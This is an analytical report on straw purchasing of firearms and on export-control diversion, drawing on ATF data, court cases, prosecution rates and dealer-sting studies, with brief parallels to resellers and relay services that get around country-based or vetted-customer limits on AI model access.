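# What straw purchasing in firearms and export control teaches about user-level AI restrictions

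## Why does a rule about who may buy lead people to buy for others?

Many laws and company policies control a product by controlling who may buy it. US federal law lets most adults buy a gun but bars some, including people with felony convictions. Export law lets manufacturers ship certain machines and computer chips to some foreign customers but not to others. The companies that run the most capable AI models refuse accounts in some countries and reserve some models for customers they have approved in advance. These rules are user-level restrictions, which allow or bar access based on who the user is rather than on the product or its use. The difficulty with all of them is that someone who passes the check can hand the product to someone who would have failed it.

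In January 2022 a woman bought a shotgun at a pawn shop in Toledo, Ohio. She filled in the federal form, stated under penalty of perjury that the gun was for herself, and passed the background check. Video shows her handing the gun to her husband before the two left in separate cars. He could not lawfully own a gun because he had a robbery conviction. *How One ATF Proposal Could Supercharge Straw Purchasing* (Parsons, 2026), written for the gun-control group Everytown, also reports that the couple had done much the same with a Glock pistol a month earlier. The background check worked correctly, since it looked up the wife and she was eligible. The case came to light because a shop employee found the two sales suspicious and contacted the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates gun dealers.

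The wife was a straw purchaser, a person who may lawfully buy and does so for someone else, usually someone who may not. US gun law calls people like the husband prohibited persons. The pawn shop was the gatekeeper, the party that must carry out the check. In export control the gatekeeper is the exporter, and for AI it is the company that runs the model or sells access to it through a cloud service. The shotgun's passage to the husband was diversion, in which lawfully sold goods or access reach someone the rules were meant to exclude. This report calls anyone in the wife's role an intermediary. In foreign trade the intermediary is usually a front company, a firm that buys in its own name and hides the real customer. For AI models, the intermediaries are account resellers and relay services, which are servers that pass many people's requests to a model through accounts that don't belong to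 those people.

### Three checks

A licensed US dealer records a gun sale on ATF's *Firearms Transaction Record* (Form 4473). The dealer first writes down the gun's maker, model and serial number. The buyer then gives a name, address and date of birth and answers questions about felony convictions, drug use, restraining orders and other grounds for refusal. If no answer rules the buyer out, the dealer examines a government-issued photo ID and sends the buyer's details to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) or to a state agency that runs the check instead. The reply is usually "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". After a "delayed" reply, the dealer may hand over the gun if three business days pass without a refusal, unless state law forbids it or the buyer is under 21 and the check needs longer.

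That last provision lets some prohibited persons through. In a May 2026 proposal to revise the rules on the form, the Justice Department reported that 91 percent of checks get an instant answer, and that about 14,600 denials over the five years to 2024 arrived after the buyer already had the gun. The yearly number fell from 4,484 to 1,679 over that period. ATF estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested* (2026) that about 22.5 million people a year fill in the form, so late denials are rare.

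The straw purchaser exploits a different gap. Question 21.a asks whether the person filling in the form is the actual buyer, and a later question asks whether he intends to pass the gun to a prohibited person. The dealer can check an identity document against the buyer's face and a name against a database, but has nothing to check these two answers against. A straw purchaser who answers truthfully will be refused, but he can pass by lying unless something in the shop gives the arrangement away.

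The form gives one example of a prohibited purchase and one of a permitted purchase. If Mr. Smith gives Mr. Jones the money and asks him to buy a gun, Mr. Jones is not the actual buyer and the dealer must refuse him, whether or not Mr. Smith could have bought it himself. If Mr. Brown spends his own money on a gun as a present for Mr. Black, and Mr. Black may lawfully have one, Mr. Brown is the actual buyer. The two sales can look identical to the dealer, because Mr. Smith made his request and handed over the money somewhere else.

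Until 1994 ATF used a narrower definition, under which a purchase was a straw purchase only if the real buyer was a prohibited person. The wider definition reached the Supreme Court in the case of Bruce Abramski, a former police officer who bought a Glock for his uncle with $400 the uncle had given him. The uncle could have bought it himself, and Abramski argued that the law applied only to "the man at the counter". Kagan (2014), in *Abramski v. United States*, rejected this for the majority, mainly because it would make the rest of the scheme ineffective. Dealers would check the identity and record of a conduit, and the sales records would name the conduit, so police who found the gun at a crime scene would learn only who had carried it out of the shop. She cited a straw purchaser whose rifles turned up among Mexican gang members and who knew his customer only as "El Mano". The ruling settled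 who legally counts as the buyer, but it gave dealers no new way to find out who that is.

ATF has proposed writing the definition into its regulations. The proposal, *Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases* (2026), on which public comment closed in August, lists purchases that would not count as a straw purchase by false statement, including one where one spouse pays and the other, living at the same address, fills in the form. The exclusion does not apply if either spouse is a prohibited person. Parsons objects that the proposal does not require dealers to verify the marriage, the shared address or the second spouse's eligibility. That objection seems right. The Toledo purchase would stay illegal, but a couple shopping together, one of the few warning signs a dealer can see, would become ordinary. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Proposed Changes to Remote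 Firearm Purchases and Transfers* describes a further proposal that would let dealers verify buyers remotely and ship the gun, in which case the dealer would not see who was standing next to the buyer.

A sale that needs an export licence involves more paperwork. The exporter works out whether the item needs a licence for its destination and, if so, applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application names the purchaser, the firm that will receive the goods, the end user and the intended use. It often needs an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what, frequently with a promise not to pass them on. *Support documents for license applications*, a part of the US export regulations, required a similar statement for most licensed sales to China above $50,000, in a version last amended in 2011. The statement had to carry the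 seal of the Chinese commerce ministry and name the importer, the end user, the end use, the quantity and the value. An exporter who knew something that contradicted it had to disclose it. Exporters and officials also screen the names against government lists of barred parties.

In export control too, the firm evidence is about the immediate customer. Screening lists work by name, and a company founded last month will not be on any of them. The statement about the end user comes from the customer's side, and it is hard to check for an exporter who may be thousands of miles away and wants to make the sale.

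An AI account usually involves less than either. The user signs up with an email address or phone number and enters a payment card if the service costs money. The company estimates the user's country from the connection's IP address. For some customers or some models, it also runs a "know your customer" (KYC) identity check like those used by banks, which requires a passport or driving licence, or registration papers for a firm. These details and checks apply to the account, but anyone with the password or access key can send the next request. Unlike gun dealers, AI companies also have many business customers who buy access to a model to build products for other people, so requests from strangers are normal traffic and a relay service can look much like a legitimate software company.

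### When is it worth buying for someone else?

Without a rule about buyers, few people would pay a stranger to go to a shop for them. The rule makes a clean record, a respectable company name or an account in the right country scarce for the people it excludes, and so gives these things a price. Whether anyone sells at that price depends on a simple comparison. Let F be the fee the intermediary receives, p the chance of being caught, L the loss if caught, and c the cost in time and effort of doing the job. An intermediary who weighs risks by their average cost will act if

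F > p × L + c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a straw buyer of a gun has a 1 percent chance of being caught, would lose $20,000 if caught, and values the effort at $50. The purchase is worthwhile to the buyer if the fee is more than 0.01 × $20,000 + $50 = $250. If the end user will pay at most $400 on top of the price of the gun, the two can agree on a fee between $250 and $400.

A control can close the gap between the two prices by raising the straw purchaser's minimum fee or by lowering what the end user will pay. Doubling either the chance of being caught or the loss if caught raises the minimum fee to $450, which prevents this deal. Doubling the effort raises it only to $300, so the deal still goes ahead. The end user will pay less for diverted goods that are less useful, such as a machine that stops working without the manufacturer's service or an AI account that the company is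 likely to close within a week. He will also pay less if he has cheaper alternatives. A prohibited person who can get a stolen gun for less will not hire a straw purchaser, so straw purchasing falls, but he still gets a gun.

The formula is crude. F need not be money. Kagan mentions loyal friends and relatives as well as paid strangers, and a wife may buy for her husband out of affection or fear. The values of p and L are what the intermediary believes them to be, which may be far from the truth. L also varies widely between people. Someone with a job and no criminal record has much to lose, while the owner of a front company may be able to abandon it and register another.

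The risk of being caught grows with repeated purchases. At 1 percent per purchase, a person who buys twenty guns on twenty occasions has about an 18 percent chance of being caught at least once. But an intermediary can spread the cost if one purchase serves many customers, which an AI account can do more easily than a shotgun, since only one person can have the gun at a time. If a single account carried the same $250 of risk and effort and served a hundred people, each would need to pay only a little over $2.50. More users would probably make the account easier to spot, which would raise p, but p would have to rise a great deal to offset splitting the cost a hundred ways.

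### What the measurements can see

Successful diversion leaves no record, so researchers work backwards from the guns that police recover. In a trace, ATF starts with the maker and serial number, follows the gun through the wholesaler to the shop that sold it, and gets the buyer's name from the shop's Form 4473. A gun's time-to-crime is the interval between its last known retail sale and its recovery. A short interval suggests diversion, since a gun found with someone other than the buyer a few weeks after its sale probably did not pass through a long chain of innocent owners.

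The National Institute of Justice's *Strategies for Disrupting Illegal Firearms Markets* (2009) describes a project whose analysts used traces to find that most crime guns in Los Angeles came from licensed dealers inside the county, often with only a few miles between the first buyer's home and that of the person who had the gun when police recovered it. Police had thought most came from neighbouring states with looser laws. The report also cites research in which one in five of the city's crime guns moved "very quickly" from legal sale to criminal use, and it interprets both findings as signs of straw purchasing. It does not say how many months count as very quickly, and the share depends on the cut-off. Only 13 percent of the crime guns that police recovered around the time of a later experiment there came from a purchase in the previous two years.

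A short time-to-crime is also compatible with a burglary, or with a buyer who commits the crime himself, and a long one does not clear the first buyer, because a diverted gun can go unused for years. The experiment in Los Angeles shows that even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret. For about a year, researchers sent a letter to people in two areas who had started a gun purchase on an odd-numbered day, warning them that passing the gun on without the required paperwork was a crime they could be prosecuted for. Buyers on even-numbered days got no letter. The only difference that emerged over the next 22 months was that people who received letters were much more likely to report their guns stolen. The researchers could not tell whether the letter prompted honest owners to report real thefts or straw purchasers to invent thefts as cover.

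Counts of recovered guns, seized shipments and closed AI accounts include only the cases someone detected. Suppose 1,000 items leak in a year and the authorities find 5 percent of them, or 50. If the leak halves and the detection rate doubles, they find 50 again, and the figures don't show that the leak shrank. A rise in cases may likewise reflect more diversion or better policing. Gun trace data are more useful for comparing places or periods in which police search and trace in the same way, but even then they don't show how many guns were diverted in total.

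Stopping all diversion is also a different aim from making it more expensive, slower or less common, as the cost condition shows. Suppose the most that a hundred prohibited persons would pay a straw purchaser is spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. At a minimum fee of $250, seventy-five of them can find a willing buyer. At $450, fifty-five still can. Successful straw purchases would still be easy to find, but diversion would have fallen by more than a quarter. The benefit of that reduction depends on the kind of harm. Each gun arms one person at a time, so diverting twenty fewer guns is a gain even if the other fifty-five get through. If the holder can copy the item, as with a technical drawing or the parameters of an AI model, the first diversion may cause most of the harm, and preventing the next twenty may achieve very little.

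## How many guns pass through straw purchasers, and does prosecuting them deter others?

Nobody knows how many guns straw purchasers buy each year. The nearest thing to a count comes from an ATF survey of the special agents behind 9,708 trafficking investigations that were opened between 2017 and 2021 and have since closed. ATF asked the agents how the guns had reached the illegal market, and they could name at least one route in 8,373 cases. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* reports that 39.5 percent of those cases involved straw purchasers and 40.7 percent involved private individuals dealing in guns without a licence. Both were present in 778 cases, which makes sense because a straw purchaser can supply an unlicensed dealer. Thefts from licensed dealers appeared in 17.3 percent of cases. Licensed dealers were themselves the traffickers in under 2 percent, compared with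 almost 9 percent in an ATF report from 2000.

Between 2017 and 2021, the number of cases with a known route fell from 1,868 to 1,526. Straw purchasers' share of those cases rose from 38.1 percent to 42.6 percent, but the number of straw cases still fell, from about 710 to about 650. That fall may mean little, because the study left out cases still open in March 2023, and the later investigations had had less time to close.

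Straw cases involved 37,749 guns, an average of 11.4 per case, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*. That is about 7,500 guns a year, while about 22.5 million people a year fill in the dealer's form. The average probably overstates the typical case. Across all kinds of trafficking, the median case involved four guns, while 55 cases with more than 250 guns each accounted for 59 percent of the total. If straw cases follow the same pattern, the wife in Toledo, with her two guns, is more typical than a ring that buys dozens.

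Straw purchasing cases were also more likely than unlicensed-dealing cases to involve at least one gun used in a shooting (23.5 percent versus 16.4 percent, among cases where agents knew whether this had happened). Gun-control advocates have misreported the 23.5 percent figure in two ways. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases”* (2026) gives it as the share of guns used in shootings, which would mean many more guns. Parsons gives it as the share of shooting cases that involved a straw purchaser, which was actually 55 percent.

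These are shares of what ATF investigated, and straw purchases are probably over-represented among them. ATF's *Investigation Outcomes* explains that the authorities usually learn of a trafficking scheme only when one of its guns turns up in a crime. They then trace the gun to its first buyer, who becomes a suspect if he was a straw purchaser, but if the gun was stolen from him, the trail may end there. ATF also has no direct jurisdiction over thefts from private owners, so the 7.9 percent of cases that involved such thefts is a poor guide to how many crime guns were stolen that way. The same process could inflate the link with shootings, since a shooting can start an investigation. ATF also acknowledges in its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* that police choose which guns to trace, so traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use.

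In surveys, prisoners usually say they got their guns from a friend, a relative or someone on the street, and few name a shop. This doesn't contradict the ATF study, because prisoners describe the last transfer, while a trace finds the first sale. The husband in Toledo, for example, would truthfully have said he got his gun from his wife. A man who bought on the street may not know whether the seller got the gun from a straw purchaser or a burglar. So the surveys show that few armed criminals buy from dealers in their own names, but not how many of their guns passed through a straw purchaser.

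The time between a gun's sale and its recovery doesn't show how many guns pass through straw purchasers either. Among guns in the ATF cases with a known time-to-crime, police recovered 58 percent within three years of the last known sale. The figure for guns recovered at crime scenes in 2021 generally was 54 percent, according to an Associated Press report cited by the NCJA, an association of criminal-justice agencies. Either a large share of ordinary crime guns comes through the same routes, or three years is too long a cut-off to separate trafficked guns from the rest.

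### The law, and a proposed exception for spouses

Prosecutors can charge a straw purchaser in two main ways. The older way is to charge the buyer with lying. Federal law forbids false statements to a licensed dealer about facts that matter to whether a sale is lawful, and a related offence covers false information in the dealer's records. Since *Abramski*, both offences have applied even when the person the gun is for could legally have bought it. The prosecutor has to prove that the buyer knowingly lied, but not that the intended recipient had a criminal record.

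In June 2022 Congress added an offence aimed at the purchase itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024), it covers buying a gun for a prohibited person, for someone who plans to use it in a felony, a terrorist crime or drug trafficking, or for someone who plans to pass it on to a person in either group. The offence applies to purchases from private sellers too, where there is no federal form to lie on. ATF's *Don't Lie for the Other Guy*, a campaign aimed at would-be straw purchasers, gives the maximum penalty as 15 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, rising to 25 years if someone uses the gun in a felony, an act of terrorism or a drug trafficking crime. To get this heavier penalty, prosecutors must also prove more than before, because they have to show that the buyer knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the customer belonged to one of the listed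 groups. Abramski's own purchase would fall outside the new offence, because his uncle was eligible to own a gun.

Most of the exclusions in the regulation that ATF proposed in May 2026 restate existing practice, including those for gifts, parents buying for their children, and owners redeeming guns from a pawn shop. The exclusion for spouses at the same address looks new. ATF included it partly because dealers had asked whether one spouse may pay while the other fills in the form. The agency also reasons that the money and the gun will probably both be marital property, and that a trace would still lead to a responsible adult at the right address. It adds that it "will not micromanage family affairs".

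These reasons make sense for two eligible spouses, but ATF itself describes one spouse buying for a prohibited spouse as a common kind of straw purchase. Everytown quotes an ATF study as finding that in over 24 percent of the cases with an identified straw purchaser, that person was the trafficker's spouse or intimate partner. Everytown wants ATF either to drop the exclusion or to add a question to the form asking whether the purchase is for a spouse, and to run a background check on the spouse if it is. The second option would address nearly all of ATF's stated reasons. An eligible couple would lose a few minutes, since most checks come back at once. A buyer could still lie in answer to the new question, but a prosecutor could then point to that specific lie.

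Everytown also objects to the form, which ATF is redesigning at the same time. The draft replaces question 21.a, about the actual buyer, with a line for the buyer to initial, stating that he has not engaged in a "straw purchase" as the instructions define it. The instructions define it only as buying for a prohibited person, though the regulation would keep the wider definition. Abramski's crime was his false answer about who the actual buyer was. On the draft form, someone in his position could apparently initial the line truthfully, and prosecutors would have no false statement to charge.

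The proposed text also contains a drafting error. ATF explains that the exclusions do not protect purchases for a prohibited person, but the text withholds them from a straw purchase "by a prohibited person", who is normally the recipient of the gun rather than the buyer. A wife who knowingly bought a gun for her barred husband would still be breaking the 2022 law, but it is less clear than ATF seems to intend whether prosecutors could also charge her with making a false statement.

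None of this is in force. ATF's list of completed reforms, updated on October 9, 2026, includes no final rule on straw purchases, and none had appeared by early December. ATF says in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that it must first answer the significant comments, and it gives no date.

### The chance of a conviction

Straw purchases are slow to investigate. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that agents building a case against one suspect monitored his phone and car, traced his gun purchases, and went through his text messages, bank records, earnings and money transfers. Rick Vasquez, who ran ATF's trafficking branch until 2014, told the paper that identifying straw purchases was "extremely, extremely difficult".

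Many investigations end without a prosecution. ATF referred at least one person to federal prosecutors in about 40 percent of the 9,708 cases. Among the unreferred cases where agents gave a reason, 46 percent lacked sufficient evidence. In another 36 percent, agents found violations that fell below the local prosecutor's threshold, which can be a minimum number of guns. A person who buys one or two guns for a friend may therefore escape prosecution even when ATF can prove the violation. The Dallas office referred 57 percent of its trafficking cases, while Phoenix referred 20 percent, although ATF counted more straw cases in Phoenix than in any other division.

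Conviction becomes much more likely after a referral. ATF reports that of 5,820 people referred to federal or state prosecutors, 4,306 were indicted and 3,978 were convicted, or 68 percent of those referred. Of the 2,933 who went to prison, 35 percent received between one month and two years, the most common sentence range. These figures cover every kind of trafficker, so the conviction rate and sentences for straw purchasers may be higher or lower.

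These figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance of being caught in the cost condition F > p × L + c. ATF recommended the charge of lying to a dealer against 1,073 people. Everytown, which also counts the offence about dealers' records, puts the share of people referred to federal prosecutors at about 30 percent, or roughly 1,750 people if that share held for all 5,820. A 68 percent conviction rate would mean between 730 and 1,190 convictions over the five years of cases.

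The next step is to divide by the number of straw purchases, which is where the data are weakest. Giffords, a gun-control organisation, cites a national survey of dealers by the researcher Garen Wintemute that suggests more than 30,000 attempted straw purchases a year, or 150,000 over five years. Dividing the convictions by the attempts gives

p ≈ 730/150,000 to 1,190/150,000 ≈ 0.5 to 0.8 percent per attempt.

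That estimate is close to the invented 1 percent in the earlier example, but it could easily be several times too high or too low. Dealers can report only the attempts they notice, and competent straw purchasers go unnoticed, so the true number of attempts is probably higher and p lower. But some straw purchasers are convicted of other offences, local police bring cases without ATF, and dealers turn away some of the attempts they spot, all of which would raise the chance of conviction per completed purchase.

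The answer also depends on what counts as being caught. ATF's *Characteristics of Firearm Traffickers, End Users, and Defendants* reports that agents identified 4,333 straw purchasers over the period. That is about 3 percent of the estimated attempts. The same range of convictions implies that between a sixth and a little over a quarter of them were convicted. For most of the others, L was probably a frightening visit from an agent and perhaps the loss of the gun.

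So far, the 2022 law has added few prosecutions relative to the number of attempted straw purchases. The Justice Department counted 525 defendants in 280 cases after about two years, but that total includes people charged under the law's separate trafficking offence. In an earlier count, which the NCJA took from the Washington Post, 80 of 207 defendants were charged with straw purchasing. If that proportion held, the law produced about 100 straw-purchase defendants a year, or one for every 300 attempts in the dealer survey. Many of them would probably have faced false-statement charges under the old law anyway.

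With the earlier figures of $20,000 for the loss and $50 for the effort, a p of 0.5 to 0.8 percent gives a minimum fee of $150 to $210 for a straw purchase. For someone with a good job, who might value the loss from a conviction at $100,000, the minimum is $550 to $850, more than the $400 that the customer in the example would pay. So the present level of prosecution could plausibly deter people with a lot to lose, if they knew the odds, while leaving plenty of others willing. Raising the maximum sentence to 15 years does little to increase L if judges keep giving most straw purchasers far less. Any punishment also comes long after the purchase. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court data, found that cases from ATF took an average of 507 days from referral to a sentence or acquittal in July 2025.

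Prohibited persons who try to buy a gun themselves by lying on the form face even less risk. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Finds Few Prosecutions of Those Denied Firearms Purchases* (2018) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Federal checks stopped 112,090 purchases in fiscal 2017. ATF sent 12,710 of these to its field offices, and by June 2018 federal prosecutors had taken up 12. Some denied buyers had made honest mistakes, and three of the 13 states audited did pursue people who were denied. Still, a prohibited person risks very little by trying to buy from a shop first and looking for a straw purchaser if refused.

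Federal prosecutors put far more effort into pursuing people caught with guns illegally than into pursuing straw purchasers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *18 U.S.C. § 922(g) Firearms Offenses* counts 7,245 convictions for unlawful possession and related acts by prohibited persons in fiscal 2025. The estimate above implies 150 to 240 convictions a year for lying to dealers in ATF's trafficking cases. Possession is much easier to prove, since police find the person with the gun and can look up their record. As a result, the straw purchaser carries only a small part of the legal risk in the transaction.

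### The Los Angeles letters

More prosecutions would raise p, but it would be cheaper to make buyers think p is higher than they had assumed. Greg Ridgeway and colleagues tested this approach in the Los Angeles letter experiment, published in 2010. The reasoning, according to the National Institute of Justice, is that straw purchasers tend to have little or no criminal record and so should be easier to deter than experienced criminals.

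The researchers chose two police districts, Devonshire and 77th Street, where residents bought many guns that police later recovered from other people. The letter reached buyers during California's ten-day wait to collect a gun, when a straw purchaser could still back out. It told the buyer that the state had a record of the purchase, and that the city would prosecute him if he transferred the gun without the required paperwork and someone used it in a crime. The police chief and the city and state attorneys' offices signed it.

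According to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, the researchers warned 878 buyers and left 1,242 unwarned, assigning them by date of purchase. Over a follow-up of 6 to 23 months, the warned buyers reported their guns stolen at 2.6 times the rate of the others. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how many of their guns became crime guns, meaning guns police recovered from a prohibited person or in connection with a crime.

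Splitting buyers by odd and even dates should produce groups of almost equal size, but only 41 percent of the 2,120 buyers were in the warned group. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so something else must have affected the split. Letters may have gone out for only part of the period, for example. If the cause was unrelated to the kind of buyer, the comparison is still valid.

The experiment found no effect on crime guns, but this is weak evidence that the letter failed, because a study of this size was unlikely to detect one. If 2 percent of the unwarned buyers' guns had become crime guns during the follow-up (25 guns), and the letter had halved that rate in the warned group (9 guns), the difference would still have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Crime guns also take time to surface, and the researchers suspected that a longer follow-up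 would have shown more.

If honest owners filed the theft reports, the letter helped the police a little, but the result is not evidence about straw purchasers. If straw purchasers filed them, the letter frightened them into preparing an alibi. A false theft report makes the buyer harder to prosecute, so a campaign meant to raise the perceived p would have lowered the actual p. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising", which seems generous when straw purchasers could have produced its only measured effect by filing false reports to protect themselves.

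### Buyers who are pressured or poorly paid

The theory behind the letter assumes that buyers can weigh the risk and say no, which some straw purchasers can't. Everytown cites a Minnesota Star Tribune review of more than two dozen cases charged around Minneapolis since 2014. Most involved women whose partner, close friend or relative had pressured them to buy, and many had a background of trauma or domestic violence. Vital City's *She Buys It, He Fires It* describes similar findings from Operation Lipstick, an anti-trafficking group founded in Boston that reviewed press accounts of women who bought guns for others. Many of those cases grew out of relationships, and the causes included fear and not knowing the law.

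Women made up only about three in ten of the straw purchasers in ATF's study (1,322 of 4,333), so the coerced women described in press accounts and charged cases, which are a selective source, are not typical. Most of the other straw purchasers were presumably men, and much less has been written about why they do it. Straw purchasing was still the main role for women, accounting for 72 percent of the female traffickers ATF agents identified.

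Coercion changes the cost condition. Let R be what refusing would cost the buyer, whether that is a beating, losing a home or the end of a relationship. She will buy if

F + R > p × L + c.

If L is $20,000 and c is $50, as before, and she would pay $5,000 to avoid the consequences of refusing, she will buy the gun for no fee unless p is above about 25 percent, which is at least thirty times the estimate above. No plausible increase in prosecutions would raise p that far. Convicting her may still be justified as punishment, and a felony conviction would stop her from passing another background check, but it will do little to deter other women in her position.

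Poverty affects the other terms. Among traffickers of all kinds whose employment status agents knew, 42 percent were unemployed, according to ATF. An unemployed person has less income to lose from a conviction and values a fee of $100 or $200 more. However, 37 percent of the traffickers whose background agents knew had no known criminal activity, and people with clean records have a reason to protect them if they understand that they could lose them.

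Everytown also cites a 2025 study for the MacArthur Foundation, in which Esprene Liddell-Quintyn and colleagues say that many women may not realise that buying a gun for someone else is a crime. Women who don't know this would perceive almost no expected penalty, whatever prosecutors do, so a warning ought to work best on them. ATF's campaign addresses them directly with the slogan "A favor can be a felony". The Los Angeles experiment did not separate buyers who were ignorant of the law from those who knew it and went ahead, so it can't show whether warnings work better on the first group.

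When a buyer is coerced, it makes more sense to prosecute the person applying the pressure. ATF agents identified 1,588 traffickers who had used straw purchasers to get guns, and the 2022 law covers conspiracy to make such a purchase as well as the purchase itself. One recruiter can use several buyers, so convicting him may prevent more purchases than convicting any one of them. Everytown's proposed check on the second spouse could also help a wife who doesn't want to buy a gun for her husband. She could tell him that the shop would check him too, so the refusal would come from the dealer instead of from her.

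## Does pressure on gun dealers reduce straw purchasing?

A dealer may refuse any sale that looks wrong to him, even if the buyer passes the background check, but he then loses the sale. Stings, lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of losing a licence are meant to give him stronger reasons to refuse. They are supplementary controls, meaning measures beyond checking the buyer's identity, and they put pressure on the dealer instead of the straw purchaser. How much they could reduce straw purchasing depends partly on how many dealers already refuse suspicious sales.

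### Test calls

Sorenson and Vittes, in *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003), had interviewers telephone 120 handgun dealers, six in each of 20 large US cities. Each dealer heard one of three randomly assigned reasons for buying the gun. When callers wanted it for themselves, 87.5 percent of dealers were willing to sell, compared with 70.8 percent when it was a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend and 52.5 percent when callers said the partner "needs it."

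The New York Times reported the last figure under a headline saying that half of dealers were willing to sell illegally. According to Reason's *Half Not True*, the industry replied that someone buying for a partner who needs a gun could be describing a lawful gift. That reply is fair, and the researchers' own follow-up supports it. They made 20 more calls in which the partner was not "allowed to" buy, and 16 dealers refused while four, or 20 percent, agreed. With so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. Dealers do respond to what customers tell them, since willingness fell by 35 percentage points in the main experiment when only the story changed.

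A 2005 test in California used a clearer script. Two women phoned handgun retailers, each saying that her boyfriend had picked out a gun and asked her to buy it. If the retailer asked, she said that it was not a gift and that the boyfriend was paying. Of the 149 retailers that answered the request, 30 (20.1 percent) agreed and 104 refused. Five suggested the lawful route of having the boyfriend go through his own background check. Nine said no but hinted at a workaround, some by saying they would overlook the caller's reason if she came to the shop.

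The retailers who agreed did not sell more guns that police later traced than the retailers who refused, which suggests that a dealer's answer on the telephone doesn't reliably predict what happens at the counter. Some who agreed had misunderstood the request as a gift despite the script, and many of the worst shops may already have closed. Of the 151 retailers who gave no answer, at least 114 had gone out of business or stopped selling handguns. The caller with the younger-sounding voice also heard "yes" much less often. So the calls are decent evidence that a sizeable minority of dealers will let a suspicious sale through, but a poor way to find the shops that supply criminals. In-person tests are more convincing but far more expensive. New York City's investigators attempted sham straw purchases from 17 gun-show sellers they already suspected, and 16 went along with it, at a cost of at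 least $30,000 per seller tested.

### What a careful dealer could stop

Pressure on dealers looks promising mainly because a few shops sell so many of the guns that police trace. In 1998, about 1.2 percent of licensed dealers had sold 57 percent of traced guns. High sales volume explains only part of this concentration. In one group of California retailers, 11 percent of the shops made 18 percent of handgun sales but sold 46 percent of the handguns later used in violent or gun-related crimes. A handgun from one of these shops was about four times as likely to be used in such a crime as a handgun from the others. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because researchers selected the shops based on the crime guns they had sold.

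A dealer's customers may affect how many of its guns end up in crimes as much as its staff do. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, which covers California sales from 1996 to 2021, reports that police were slightly less likely to recover a gun if it came from a high-volume dealer. The risk that police would recover a handgun within a year of its sale rose by 6 percent for each extra percentage point of the dealer's sales that the state denied. Some of the people denied presumably return with a straw purchaser.

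Records from a Philadelphia lawsuit give a rough idea of how many straw purchasers a careful dealer would notice. The city is suing two gun shops and pays the public-health researcher Daniel Webster $600 an hour as an expert. Webster (2025), in *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH*, counts at least 27 people whom prosecutors charged over straw purchases at the two shops, involving 114 guns. A former ATF agent, also working for the city, reviewed the paperwork and concluded that 11 of the 27 had shown signs that staff should have spotted, such as repeated cash purchases of near-identical pistols. Those 11 bought 78 of the guns. On these figures, an alert dealer could have stopped about two-thirds of the guns while missing most of the buyers, because bulk buyers are the easiest to notice. The agent found no obvious signs in the paperwork for the other 16, despite working for the side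 with an interest in finding them, though some may have behaved suspiciously in the shop.

Dealers have had little financial reason to watch for straw purchases. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* (2026) estimates that dealers received $695 million from selling about 930,000 trafficked guns between 2017 and 2023, or roughly $750 a gun. The total is probably too high, because Everytown counts every crime gun recovered within three years of sale as trafficked. But the price per gun is a reasonable guide to the revenue a dealer gives up by refusing a sale.

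A dealer has to weigh the profit from a suspicious sale against the chance of being punished. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the US has more than 60,000 gun retailers, and in fiscal 2022 ATF inspected nearly 7,000 licensees and revoked the licences of fewer than 1 percent of them. At that pace, a shop can expect an inspection every eight or nine years, though ATF's goal is every three, and its chance of losing its licence in a given year is around one in a thousand. Suppose a shop is worth $1 million to its owner and earns $150 on each gun (both invented figures). The expected loss is then $1,000 a year, which the profit from seven suspicious sales would cover. Everytown describes a Mississippi dealer that sold one trafficker about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols in five transactions in 2022. Six people went to prison over the scheme, but the dealer faced no penalty.

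### Stings in Chicago, Detroit and Gary

In the late 1990s Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, tried to make illegal sales riskier for gun dealers, and all three cities sued dealers. Chicago police began an undercover operation in November 1998 with the dozen shops that had sold the most crime guns. Webster (2003) reports that officers caught many of them making blatantly illegal sales. ATF then investigated, and prosecutors charged several of the dealers. In Gary, police filmed four suspicious purchases. ProPublica describes one in a pawn shop, where a male officer said he lacked the required permit and the clerk suggested putting the gun in his female companion's name.

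*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster et al., 2006) counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of retail sale, before and after stings in Chicago, Detroit and Gary. The number dropped abruptly by 46.4 percent in Chicago (95 percent confidence interval: 30.5 to 58.6 percent) and declined gradually in Detroit. It did not change significantly in Gary, but Gary is a much smaller city, so a real effect there would be harder to tell from chance. Comparison cities had no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit, so a national trend is unlikely to explain the declines.

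The Chicago result is striking because it covers the whole city, including guns from shops that police never tested. Webster infers that other dealers heard about the stings and became more careful. Straw purchasers may also have heard about them and stayed away from gun shops for a while. Either change would reduce diversion, but the purchasers' caution would probably fade sooner.

New York City later went after dealers in other states and added supervision. Twenty-four dealers caught by its investigators agreed to follow a set of sales practices under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of them and found that the chance of New York police later recovering a gun sold by these dealers fell by 82 percent. The city had chosen the dealers because their guns kept turning up in trafficking cases, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway after an unusually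 bad period. The other 14 dealers may also have done worse than these ten. Even so, the fall seems too large for luck and selection to explain fully.

### Badger Guns

The most detailed evidence about a single shop comes from Milwaukee. In the late 1990s, a store later known as Badger Guns sold more than half of the guns city police recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. On May 9, 1999, a local newspaper reported that no other shop in the country had more crime guns traced to it. The next day, the store stopped selling the small, cheap handguns known as "Saturday night specials".

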